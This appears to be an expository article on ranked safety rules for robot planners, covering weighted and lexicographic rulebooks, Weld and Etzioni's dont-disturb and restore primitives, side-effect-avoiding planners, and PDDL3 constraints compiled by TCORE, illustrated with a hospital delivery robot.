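# Ranked Safety Rules for Robots: Specification Languages and the Planners That Enforce Them

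## What ranked safety rules are and what a planner does with them

Ranked safety rules are requirements on a robot's behaviour that a designer writes in a formal language and ranks by importance. A planner, the program that decides what the robot does next, checks the robot's possible actions against these rules and discards or demotes the ones that break them. Much of the research concerns self-driving cars, which sometimes cannot keep every rule. For example, an obstacle may block the lane when the car is too close to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* to introduce the rulebook, their name for a ranked set of rules. They developed it for the company nuTonomy's cars but describe the techniques as independent of the domain.

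The best-known ranked rule set is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround", and the ranking is part of the laws' wording. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second.

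### States, actions and plans

A planner works on a model that describes the world as states and actions. A state is the condition of everything relevant at one moment. An action takes the world from one state to another. Its precondition must hold before the robot can carry it out, and its effect holds afterwards. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, part of artint.info's online textbook of artificial intelligence, illustrates this with a delivery robot called Rob. Rob moves between four places, and the model also records four yes-or-no facts: whether Rob has coffee, whether Rob has mail, whether mail is waiting, and whether a man called Sam wants coffee. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. The precondition for picking up coffee is that Rob is at the coffee shop and has no coffee, and the effect is that Rob has coffee.

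A goal is a condition that the designer wants to hold. An achievement goal must be true in the final state (for example, Sam no longer wants coffee), while a maintenance goal must be true in every state along the way. Safety requirements are often maintenance goals. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the goal holds. artint.info's *Forward Planning* treats states as points, draws an arrow wherever an action leads from one point to another, and looks for a path. For a car, the plan is usually a trajectory, which is the car's motion over some stretch of time, and the planner has infinitely many trajectories to search.

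*A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning* (Geffner and Bonet, 2013) compares planning with two other ways to control a robot. A programmer can write the controller by hand, but the result is often brittle because no programmer foresees every contingency. A system can also learn its controller from experience. A planner derives the behaviour from a model, but this problem is intractable in the worst case, even when the robot has complete information and every action has a certain outcome. One small game in the book, in which an agent looks for gold on a board of sixteen squares, has more than 35 million states.

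In return, the designer can write rules declaratively, stating what must hold and leaving the planner to find out how. The declarative rule "Never enter the restricted ward" covers every plan the planner can construct, including routes that no programmer thought of. A hospital that closes a second ward can add one line without changing the search program.

The planner checks the rules only in its model, so the reliability of those checks depends on the model. In one version of Rob's model, Rob keeps the coffee until Rob delivers it. According to artint.info, this implies that Rob can never drop, drink or lose the coffee and that no thief can take it. Every plan in that model would satisfy a rule against spilling coffee, even if the real robot spilled it.

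### Scoring a broken rule

A hard constraint is a rule that every acceptable plan must satisfy, so the planner rejects any plan that breaks it. A soft constraint, or preference, is a rule that an acceptable plan may break, but breaking it makes the plan worse. To calculate how much worse, the planner needs a violation score, a number that is zero when the plan satisfies the rule and grows as the plan breaks it more badly.

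Censi and colleagues define a rule as simply a scoring function. In their speed-limit example, the choice of function determines whether a speeding car benefits from slowing down. If the rule scores 1 when the car ever exceeds 45 km/h and 0 otherwise, slowing down after exceeding the limit does not lower the score. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down helps, and if the designer multiplies that time by the largest excess speed, the size of the excess counts too. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision will still slow down as much as it can.

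Scores can keep their physical units. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that strays at most 1 m into the next lane can score 1 m on the rule to stay in lane. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) scores violations from 0 to 1 at three levels: at one moment, for one instance of the rule (one pedestrian, say), and in total over all instances. Defining these scores is tedious, but to do it the designer has to answer questions that a rule like "keep clear of people" leaves open, such as whether brushing past two patients is worse than coming very close to one.

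### A hospital robot with four rules

Consider a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital. Its designer has written four rules, here in falling order of priority:

- r1: keep out of the clearance around people. The score is the depth of the intrusion in metres.
- r2: keep out of the restricted ward. The score is the number of seconds inside.
- r3: deliver on time. The score is the number of minutes late, and non-delivery counts as 60.
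- r4: close doors. The score is the number of doors left open.

The planner has found four plans. The last column multiplies the scores by the weights 100, 2, 10 and 1 and adds them up.

| Plan | What the robot does | r1 (m) | r2 (s) | r3 (min) | r4 (doors) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Takes the direct corridor, past waiting patients | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| P2 | Cuts through the restricted ward | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
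| P3 | Goes the long way round | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 61 |
| P4 | Stays put | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 600 |

Delivery is one of the rules here, and failing to deliver carries a 60-point penalty. Without that rule, P4 would break nothing and beat every other plan.

### Weights

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes weighting as the most common way to set priorities in motion planning. The planner picks the plan with the lowest weighted total, which in the table is P1 with 20. In P1 the robot squeezes past the patients, even though keeping clear of people is the top rule and has by far the largest weight.

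The reason is that weights set exchange rates between rules. At 100 points a metre and 10 points a minute, ten centimetres of intrusion adds the same penalty as one minute of delay. That rate applies even if nobody at the hospital agreed to it. It also depends on the units. If the designer had measured r1 in centimetres and kept the weight of 100, P1 would total 2,000. Halder and colleagues object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misread and often require the designer to normalise the scores first.

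If the designer raises the weights to 400 on r1 and 4 on r2, P1 and P2 each get a penalty of 80, P3 still gets 61, and the robot takes the long way round. But a plan with a 15 cm intrusion and no other fault would get a penalty of 60, so the planner would choose it over P3. With a weight of 1,000 on r1, the same would happen with a 6 cm intrusion. The designer can find weights that protect the top rule for any fixed list of plans, but the list changes with every corridor.

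The designer wanted strict priority, which means that no gain on the lower-ranked of two rules can make up for any loss on the higher. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of ranking collision avoidance above the correct use of turn signals. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist who works on rulebooks, argues against weights in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*: "If safety truly comes first, you can't capture that with a single weight."

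This is right as a general claim, and a short proof shows that no single number can capture the ranking, however it is calculated. Suppose one number could summarise r1 and r3 for every conceivable plan. Plans that intrude by exactly 0.2 m but differ in how late they are would span a stretch of the number line. Plans that intrude by 0.21 m would span another stretch, entirely above the first. Every possible distance would need its own stretch, and no two could overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But there are more distances than fractions, so no such number exists.

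However, the proof applies only to scores that vary continuously, and weights do work in special cases. Halder and colleagues list linear problems, convex problems (roughly, those in which any blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable and scores no worse than the same blend of their scores) and rules with yes-or-no scores. Rounding also helps. If r1 is measured in whole centimetres and the scores of lower-ranked rules have a known maximum, a large enough weight on r1 will protect it. Their own planner relies on this kind of rounding. For convex problems, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) gives an exact condition for weights to reproduce the ranked answer. The weights must belong to a set determined by the problem's geometry, and making the top weight very large does not guarantee that they do.

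### Hard constraints

The designer can instead make r1 and r2 hard constraints and leave r3 and r4 soft, which rules out P1 and P2. P3 has a lower total than P4, 61 against 600, so the robot goes the long way round. The planner can no longer accept an intrusion, however much time it would save.

Now suppose a cleaning crew closes the long way round and a team with a hospital bed needs the spot where the robot is standing. This rules out P3 and P4. Both remaining plans break a hard constraint, so the problem is infeasible and the planner returns nothing, but the robot still has to do something. Wongpiromsarn raises the same difficulty with a car that must either brake and perhaps hit a pedestrian or swerve and perhaps hit an oncoming vehicle, a situation that a scheme of hard and soft constraints can only declare unsolvable.

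A standard repair is to model hard constraints as costs. artint.info's *Optimization* makes each such cost either infinite or finite but larger than all the soft costs combined. With finite costs, the planner finds the plans that break the fewest hard constraints and picks the one with the lowest soft cost. If the robot passes at most ten doors and lateness cannot score above 60, the soft costs in the hospital never exceed 610, so a penalty of 1,000 is enough. The planner then returns a plan even when P3 and P4 are unavailable, but it ignores the designer's ranking of r1 above r2. P1 and P2 each break one hard constraint and cost 1,000, so whether the robot crowds a patient or crosses a ward depends on how the program breaks ties.

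### Ranking

Lexicographic choice preserves the ranking of the rules. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) formally defines plan x as better than plan y if x scores lower on some rule and the two score exactly the same on every higher-ranked rule. A plan is optimal if no other plan is better.

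The planner can choose a plan from the table by elimination. The lowest score on r1 is 0, which removes P1. Among the remaining plans, the lowest score on r2 is 0, which removes P2. P3 then beats P4 on r3, with a score of 6 against 60. The planner never checks r4, so the only open door in the table doesn't affect the choice. If the long way round and the robot's parking spot are unavailable, only P1 and P2 remain. The planner returns P2 because it scores 0 on r1 and P1 scores 0.2. The robot then spends twenty seconds in the restricted ward but stays clear of the patients. Searching for a plan that breaks the ranked rules least is called minimum-violation planning.

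A ranking always gives an answer as long as there is a finite list of plans to choose from. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility on principle, arguing that a machine in the world must "keep calm and choose the least catastrophic option" even when every outcome is bad. *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning* (2019) makes the same point in comparing a ranked search with a weighted sum and with a search under tightening constraints. The ranked problem sets no limits on the competing resources, so the planner does not have to find a plan that stays within them.

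Ranking also avoids the problem of units, since the planner never adds metres to minutes, and measuring r1 in centimetres changes no comparison. It also makes the robot's choices easier to explain. Wongpiromsarn complains that a blended total makes it hard to see why a robot acted as it did. After a lexicographic choice, an investigator can name the rule that decided it and the two scores that differed.

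However, strict priority can sacrifice a lot under a lower rule to avoid a small violation of a higher one. Suppose that only P1 and P4 are available in the hospital example. The ranking selects P4, and the patient goes without medicine so that the robot can avoid an intrusion of 20 cm. It would do the same for an intrusion of one centimetre. Hard constraints also select P4. The weighted sum selects P1, and most nurses would probably agree with that choice. The designer can reply that the fault lies in the rules, which could score a one-centimetre intrusion as zero and count a missed dose of an urgent drug as harm to a person, under a rule at the top of the list. This seems the right reply, but it means that a ranking works well only if its rules score violations well, and that strict priority is appropriate only where the designer believes that no gain under a lower rule could make up for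 violating a higher one.

Not every pair of rules needs a strict ranking. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats the weighted sum as the case in which all rules have equal rank. A designer can therefore rank safety strictly above everything else and still use weights to trade punctuality against closed doors.

A designer could also leave the rules unranked and write the exceptions into them: never enter the ward, unless every other route crowds a patient, unless the ward is in isolation, and so forth. Halder and colleagues consider this cumbersome and often intractable, since the designer would have to list every combination of rules that might conflict instead of ranking the rules once.

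The designer therefore writes the rules with their scores, ranks them, checks them, gives them to the planner, and then tests what the robot does. The check has to come before the planning because a ranked planner does not fail visibly. A program with infeasible hard constraints halts, but a lexicographic planner returns its best plan even when the rules are faulty. For example, none of the four hospital rules forbids the robot to leave the medicine unattended outside the patient's door, so the planner could return a plan that does this.

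## A small language with three ranks, and its planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, designed a rule language small enough to follow from its syntax to the planner's search. It has two kinds of safety rule, dont-disturb and restore. The ranking is fixed, with dont-disturb above the user's goal and restore below it. The language doesn't score violations, so a plan either keeps a rule or breaks it.

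Two imagined accidents show what the planner was meant to prevent. In one, a construction robot told to fill a pothole fills it but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, a softbot, or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. The second accident was plausible, since Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describe a working agent at the University of Washington that issued file commands through a UNIX shell.

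Weld and Etzioni considered stronger languages but settled for a weaker one that an ordinary planner can enforce. With a utility function, which scores every state of the world, the planner might have to examine every plan to find the best one. Their planner instead accepts any plan that meets its constraints and reaches the goal. With a general temporal logic, the planner could be required to prove that each action is harmless, but finding such proofs is intractable. A programmer could also build safe reactions into the agent by hand, but would have to redo the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

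### The two primitives

Each rule contains a logical sentence C, in which a variable such as f stands for every object. This rule protects files that have no backup:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or". For each file f, either a copy is on tape or f still exists, and the agent must not make both statements false.

For the exact definition, let w₀ describe the world at the start and wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. Let θ be a substitution, which replaces the variables in C with particular objects, and read ⊨ as "entails". A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

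if w₀ ⊨ Cθ, then wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

In other words, every instance of C that was true at the start must be true after each action. The agent may ignore any instance that was false at the start. In the paper's example, C is the condition that nobody else can read Gore's files, but one of them, his .plan file, is already readable. The agent must not expose any of the others, but it need not protect that one. A dont-disturb rule against being in the restricted ward keeps the hospital robot out only if it starts outside. A robot that starts inside may stay there, or leave and come back.

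This exemption makes the rules easy to combine. Any set of dont-disturb rules is consistent, because an agent that does nothing creates no new violation and so satisfies them all. Ordinary behavioural constraints, which require C to be true over some period, can contradict each other. To check whether two of them do, the designer has to determine whether any possible world makes both true, and no algorithm can do that for all sentences of first-order logic.

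This guarantee is limited, because a consistent set of rules can still block ordinary orders. If a designer protects every open door and every closed door, the rules are consistent, but the robot can no longer open or close any door. Bad combinations of rules therefore show up as refused orders.

Weld and Etzioni illustrate consistency with dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They read it as an order not to change whether P is true of anything. But their definition protects only instances that are true at the start, and a contradiction has none, so the rule has no effect. The designer can get the intended effect by writing two rules, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)).

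The second primitive, restore, is for things that the agent may disturb for a while, such as drawers, phones and kitchen utensils. For example, restore(compressed(f)) tells a softbot to recompress any files that it has unpacked. If G is the user's goal, a plan of n actions satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

if w₀ ⊨ Cθ, then wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Only the final state wₙ matters here, and the last clause exempts the agent when the goal contradicts the rule. If the user asks for an uncompressed copy of a file, the agent does not have to compress it again.

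Weld and Etzioni also want the goal to take priority over restore when every plan that achieves the goal leaves something unrestored, but their definition does not cover that case. For example, a goal to print a file does not entail leaving the file uncompressed, so a plan that leaves it uncompressed violates restore even if no other plan can print it. The agent still carries out the order because its planner drops clean-up tasks that it cannot achieve. The goal's priority over restore therefore comes partly from the search procedure.

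### Testing each new action

The planner builds a plan by finding a condition that has to become true, adding an action that makes it true, and treating that action's preconditions as new subgoals. It leaves actions unordered where their order does not matter, and a plan satisfies a dont-disturb rule only if every permitted order does. Planners of this kind already check whether a new action would undo a condition that another action needs, and Weld and Etzioni extend that check to safety rules.

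Before adding an action, the planner computes violation(E, C) for each of the action's effects E and each rule's sentence C. The result is "false" if the effect cannot break the rule, "true" if it necessarily does, and otherwise a condition R under which it does. For instance, if C is P ∨ Q and E makes P false, E breaks the rule only if Q is also false, so R is ¬Q.

Unless the result is "false", the planner must respond in one of four ways:

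- Disavow: if E was already true at the start, the planner adds the action. This lets a softbot delete a temporary file that it created itself, since the file did not exist at the start.
- Confront: if E occurs only when some condition S holds, the planner adds the action together with a subgoal that S be false when the agent carries it out.
- Evade: the planner works out what must hold before the action for R to be false afterwards, and adds that as a subgoal.
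- Refuse: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

Suppose the softbot has to free disk space and considers the command "rm paper.tex". One effect of the command is that paper.tex is no longer a file. Comparing this effect with the backup rule gives the condition R that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner cannot disavow the effect, because the file existed at the start, and it cannot confront it, because the command deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade by adding the subgoal that paper.tex be on tape before the deletion, which leads it to add an archiving step. Otherwise, it has to refuse the command. If the tape drive is broken and only deleting valuable files would free enough space, the agent refuses the user's order, as the ranking requires.

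Confrontation can produce plans the designer would not like. Suppose a dont-disturb rule protects quiet in the hospital, and opening a fire door sounds an alarm if the alarm is armed. The planner may add a step that disarms the alarm. That step obeys the rule, and only another rule protecting the alarm would prevent it.

### What the test costs

Each call to the test takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of the action's effects and c is the number of literals (simple statements or their negations) in the rule after the planner rewrites it as a conjunction of "or" clauses. Testing an action with four effects against a rule with five literals takes about 20 comparisons, and testing it against twenty such rules takes about 400. The responses are also quick to compute. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time linear in the size of the initial state, and confronting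 takes time linear in the size of S. Evading takes as long as working R back through the action.

When the planner has not yet decided which object an action will involve, the test may return too broad a condition and cause the planner to reject a harmless action. The resulting plans are still safe, but the planner may miss other safe plans. Weld and Etzioni believe that fixing this would make the test exponential in the worst case.

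They claim that each test for potential harm takes polynomial time, but finding a safe plan can take much longer. Each refusal removes a branch from the search, which may speed it up. Confronting and evading remove no branches and can add subgoals. The only safe plans may also lie much deeper in the search than the unsafe ones, and if there is no safe plan, the planner may never halt.

Later planners try to recognise such dead ends early. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies conditions that must be false throughout a plan, a simple case of the temporal logic constraints in the planning language PDDL3. The planner learns during the search which states lead inevitably to the forbidden condition, so it can abandon them before the violation occurs. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than only discarding each state in which the condition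 held. The rules do not exempt violations that exist at the start.

### Cleaning up afterwards

The planner handles restore rules in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal, ignoring tidiness. It then uses the violation test to find every effect of the plan's actions that conflicts with a restore rule. If the rule was true of the object at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal to make it true again. If it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next one. Restore rules aren't ranked against each other, so when two clean-up goals conflict, the order in which the planner tries them can determine which one it achieves.

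Clean-up actions can make new messes, so the planner tests them too. In the paper's kitchen example, wiping the counter drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can add a step to sweep the floor or have the agent catch the crumbs as they fall.

This procedure can miss a tidy plan. Suppose the hospital robot can reach the patient through an ordinary door or through a fire door that it can push open but not close. Both routes are safe, so the first phase may choose the fire door. The second phase then has no way to close it, even though the other route would have left nothing to tidy. A lexicographic planner would have chosen the ordinary door, because the two plans tie on safety and delivery and only one leaves a door open. Weld and Etzioni could have let the second phase revise the first phase's choices, but that might require searching every possible way of reaching the goal.

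They accept the flaw because it never arose in the cases they had investigated. For example, a softbot could search through compressed mail files and easily recompress them. They give two reasons why clean-up tends to succeed. First, most actions in software and kitchens are reversible, partly because people equip these places with undo commands and dishwashers. Second, they conjecture that a planner can usually achieve clean-up goals in any order without undoing earlier ones. If both hold, the extra work grows only linearly with the number of clean-up goals. The first reason applies much less to robots that cut, glue or pour concrete, and even in a kitchen an unachievable clean-up goal could keep the planner from halting.

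Some rules fall between the two primitives. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith describe a grocery trip that starts with unlocking the house and ends with locking it again. A dont-disturb rule on the locked door would forbid the trip, while a restore rule would let the door stand open the whole time the shopper is away. They suggest measuring how far the world differs from its initial state after each action and adding up the differences, so that the planner would prefer plans that cause shorter disturbances. They do not work out how to compute such plans.

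### Used resources and harm through inaction

Neither primitive suits resources that the agent has to use up. The agent can't make an omelette under a dont-disturb rule on eggs, and no clean-up step can satisfy a restore rule on them. Weld and Etzioni consider a third primitive, min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. However, the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, and they had rejected utility functions to avoid that kind of search.

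The two primitives also leave out the First Law's ban on harm through inaction, so an agent that never moves satisfies them. Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves, and they consider the message that asks users whether they really want to delete all their files a rudimentary form of vigilance. They suggest giving each primitive an argument that specifies whose actions it covers. With "self", the rules work as before. With "Sam", the agent would clean up after Sam and try to stop his safety violations, and with "everyone", it would do this for all agents.

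They raise several objections to their own suggestion. The agent does not know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy away things they are still using. They also expect users to find vigilance extremely annoying. The most serious problem is that an agent with incomplete information may always have some danger left to look for, so it might turn down useful work and spend all its time watching for accidents. Strict priority makes this worse, because even a slight chance of discovering a danger could outrank delivering medicine.

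Later robot designs deal with inaction in different ways. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot that shares a space with a human and with objects classed as safe or dangerous. When the robot predicts that the human will walk towards danger, its planner proposes points where the robot could intercept them, and prefers the option that keeps the human furthest from the danger. This is workable, but the robot needs a list of known dangers and a prediction of where the person will go.

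*AutoRT* (2024) presents a system that uses large pretrained models to direct many robots. Its version of the First Law drops the inaction clause. The paper explains that the robots have limited agency and that the designers do not want to bias them towards inaction. It also ranks a robot's self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for tasks that endangered the robots than the other way round.

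A designer can also require some action without asking the robot to watch over people. In *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023), rules about states can force the robot to act when the current state is unsafe, and the planner minimises the time or cost of restoring safety. Under such a rule, a robot that started inside the restricted ward would have to leave, which dont-disturb never requires.

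### When the assumptions fail

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action is indivisible and has fully predictable effects. The file example depends on all of these assumptions. If the agent wrongly believes that paper.tex is on tape, it will delete the only copy. The same happens if archiving fails unnoticed, or if another user wipes the tape before the agent deletes the file.

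The theory also relies heavily on the assumption that nothing but the robot changes the world, because that assumption makes doing nothing safe. Doing nothing is not safe when a hospital team with a bed needs the robot's spot. If every option then breaks a dont-disturb rule, the problem is infeasible, as with any hard constraints. The consistency result also fails without the assumption, because when a nurse opens a door that a dont-disturb rule protects, even a robot that has done nothing no longer meets the definition.

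Each action description must also list every change that the action makes, because the planner draws no inferences about the world. For example, a description of moving block A from B to C must state that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. The violation test cannot detect an effect that the designer leaves out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that such gaps are inevitable in complex real-world settings, whether people write the models or machines learn them.

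Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, answered the call to arms by dropping the assumption that each action's outcome is certain. They used Markov decision processes, in which each action has several possible results with known probabilities, for teams of agents working with people. Their four types of safety constraint can require behaviour as well as forbid it. They proved that their algorithm enforces the constraints correctly and reported results from a real-world deployment.

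### Protecting what nobody listed

A dont-disturb or restore rule protects only what the designer lists. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), which does not cite Weld and Etzioni, instead counts any change that is not part of the goal as a side effect. Its simplest planner looks for the plan that changes the fewest facts. Such a side effect is exactly a broken restore rule if the designer has written one restore rule for every fact and one for its negation.

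The planner finds the plan with the fewest side effects by penalizing each one. After reaching the goal, it must add a bookkeeping action for every fact that the goal does not mention. The action carries no penalty if the fact has its original value and a penalty of 1 if the fact has changed, so the complete plan with the lowest total penalty changes the fewest facts. Because the planner counts side effects while choosing how to reach the goal, it avoids the fire-door mistake.

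However, the number of changed facts can be a poor measure of harm. In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil in every cell it touches, which stops animals from entering. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. An ordinary planner took 0.5 seconds to find a plan that changed 17 facts and blocked all three animal goals. Minimising changed facts cut the number to 13, but it took 20.2 seconds and still left all three goals blocked. Minimising blocked goals instead left only one blocked and took 38 seconds.

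Across all the test domains, avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. Irrelevant objects added a lot of time. In a storage problem, tripling the number of objects raised the time just to set up the search for the fewest changed facts from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds. The method also accounts only for what other agents can do immediately after the plan ends, and assumes they do not act while the robot is working. To protect their goals, it needs a list of what those goals might be.

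*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a stricter agent, which may change only features of the world that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and asks the user about others. The questions take up the user's time, but a forgotten permission leads to a question or a worse plan, whereas a forgotten dont-disturb rule can lead to a deleted file.

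All of these planners still need a model that can represent the harm. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, point out that if the model has no fact for whether a vase is broken, the user cannot directly include keeping the vase intact in the goal. They add that when a model is learned from data, its users may not know which facts it contains and so may leave things out of their goals. But a learned model with a large vocabulary could also let a planner detect side effects that its users never thought of.

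## Writing hard constraints and searching only the plans that obey them

Weld and Etzioni's language has two forms of safety rule and a planner built for them. A designer who needs other rules, such as a deadline or a ban that ends when a nurse gives permission, can use a more general language such as PDDL3, linear temporal logic (LTL), Tumato or CDL. Each has its own way of making the planner obey the rules.

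A planner is sound if every plan it returns reaches the goal and obeys every hard constraint in the model. It is complete if it returns such a plan whenever one exists. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound planner may send the robot into the restricted ward, while an incomplete one may leave the medicine undelivered.

### Constraints in PDDL3

PDDL is the standard language for planning problems. A domain file describes the available actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extend the language so that a designer can also constrain the states along the way. The constraints go in a field called :constraints, where the hospital robot's top two rules might look like this:

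```
(:constraints (and
  (forall (?p - person) (always (not (crowding ?p))))
  (always (not (at robot ward)))))
```

The first line is r1 and the second is r2. "Crowding" is a yes-or-no fact that the designer has to define, for instance as being anywhere inside the clearance around a person. With delivery as the goal, the only plan left is P3, the long way round.

The constraints apply to the plan's trace, which *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) defines as the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that the plan produces from the initial state s₀. The main operators are:

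- always φ: φ is true in every state of the trace.
- sometime φ: φ is true in at least one state.
- at-most-once φ: φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch of states. A robot that may use the lift at most once can stay in it for ten steps but cannot come back.
- sometime-before φ ψ: if φ is true in some state, ψ was true in an earlier one.
- within n φ: φ is true in some state no later than time n. In plans whose actions have no durations, n counts steps, and several simultaneous actions count as one step.

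The constraint `(sometime-before (at robot ward) (cleared ward))` forbids the robot to enter the ward until the ward has been cleared. The constraint is still satisfied even if a nurse withdraws the clearance before the robot arrives, since one earlier state with clearance is enough. To require current clearance, a designer can write an `always` constraint that the ward is cleared whenever the robot is in it.

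Gerevini and Long let designers put constraints in the domain file as well as the problem file, because some constraints are safety conditions, laws or operating procedures that every valid plan in the domain must satisfy. The hospital could write r2 once in the domain file instead of repeating it for each delivery order.

They kept the language small by not letting designers nest one temporal operator inside another and by having constraints describe states rather than actions. A rule like "never sound the horn" therefore needs a fact that records whether the horn has sounded. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* adds constraints on actions. Unlike dont-disturb, an always constraint also covers the initial state, so if the robot starts inside the ward, no plan can satisfy r2.

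### Compiling the constraints away

Many fast planners accept only actions and a final goal. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents TCORE, a program that translates a problem with constraints into one that such planners can solve. TCORE changes the action descriptions so that the planner cannot choose a step that breaks a rule.

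For each action a and condition φ, TCORE computes the regression R(φ, a), which is true before the action exactly when φ will be true after it. It does this by replacing every fact f in φ with "a makes f true, or f is already true and a does not make it false". To enforce always φ, it gives each action the extra precondition that R(¬φ, a) be false. Suppose a lift takes the robot into the ward if someone has set it to the third floor. To enforce r2, TCORE gives the lift action the precondition that the lift is not set to the third floor. Driving through the ward door always puts the robot in the ward, so that action gets a precondition that is never true.

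To enforce rules about the past, TCORE adds facts that record what has already happened. For "no ward before clearance", it adds the fact seen-cleared, which becomes true when an action clears the ward. Any action that would put the robot in the ward then requires seen-cleared. TCORE handles at-most-once rules similarly. No later action can repair a plan that has broken one of these rules, so TCORE blocks the action that would break it.

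A sometime constraint is different because the plan may satisfy it later. TCORE adds a fact that becomes true when the plan satisfies the constraint and makes that fact part of the goal. For "whenever the robot enters an isolation room, it must later disinfect itself", entering a room makes the fact false and disinfecting makes it true again.

Bonassi and colleagues prove that the compiled problem has a solution if and only if the original does, and that its solutions obey the constraints. A planner that is sound and complete for ordinary problems is therefore also sound and complete when run on TCORE's output. The proof covers only the operators that don't take numbers, which excludes `within`.

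They tested TCORE on 416 problems from five domains of the fifth International Planning Competition. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. LTL-E and LTL-P also compile constraints, but for the richer language LTL. OPTIC, MIPS and SGPLAN handle PDDL3 directly. The table gives the number of problems each planner solved.

| Domain (problems) | TCORE | LTL-E | OPTIC | MIPS | SGPLAN | LTL-P |
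|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover (94) | 92 | 35 | 33 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| TPP (98) | 22 | 58 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trucks (79) | 78 | 41 | 67 | 29 | 35 | 0 |
| Openstack (90) | 88 | 78 | 89 | 89 | 0 | 10 |
| Storage (55) | 31 | 23 | 30 | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Total (416) | 311 | 235 | 228 | 143 | 50 | 19 |

The experimenters built each problem from an existing plan by turning the preferences that plan satisfied into hard constraints, so all 416 problems had solutions. TCORE failed on 105 because it ran out of time or memory, and many of these were in the TPP domain. TCORE must first ground the problem, which means writing out a separate action for every combination of objects, and it never finished this step on several TPP problems. LTL-E works on the general action descriptions and solved more than twice as many TPP problems as TCORE. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025)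 addresses this weakness with methods that compile constraints without unnecessary grounding.

A planner can instead track the constraints during the search. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) describes a planner, TempLM, that represents each constraint as a time interval in which some condition must hold. Adding an action to a partial plan may introduce new conditions, so TempLM updates the intervals each time. OPTIC, which also tracks constraints directly, was generally faster than TCORE on problems that both solved, because compiling takes time. It also did well in Openstack, where no constraint, once broken, could be repaired later in the plan. Most safety rules are of this kind, so a designer who writes only "always" and "never before" rules may lose little by using such a planner.

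### Preferences and their metric

A designer can also mark a PDDL3 constraint as a preference, which a valid plan may break. Each preference has a name, and the expression (is-violated name) counts how many preferences with that name the plan breaks. The designer writes a metric that sums the weighted counts, and the planner minimises it. In Gerevini and Long's example, three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks the first and third scores 11, which is worse than the 6 scored by a plan that breaks the second and third.

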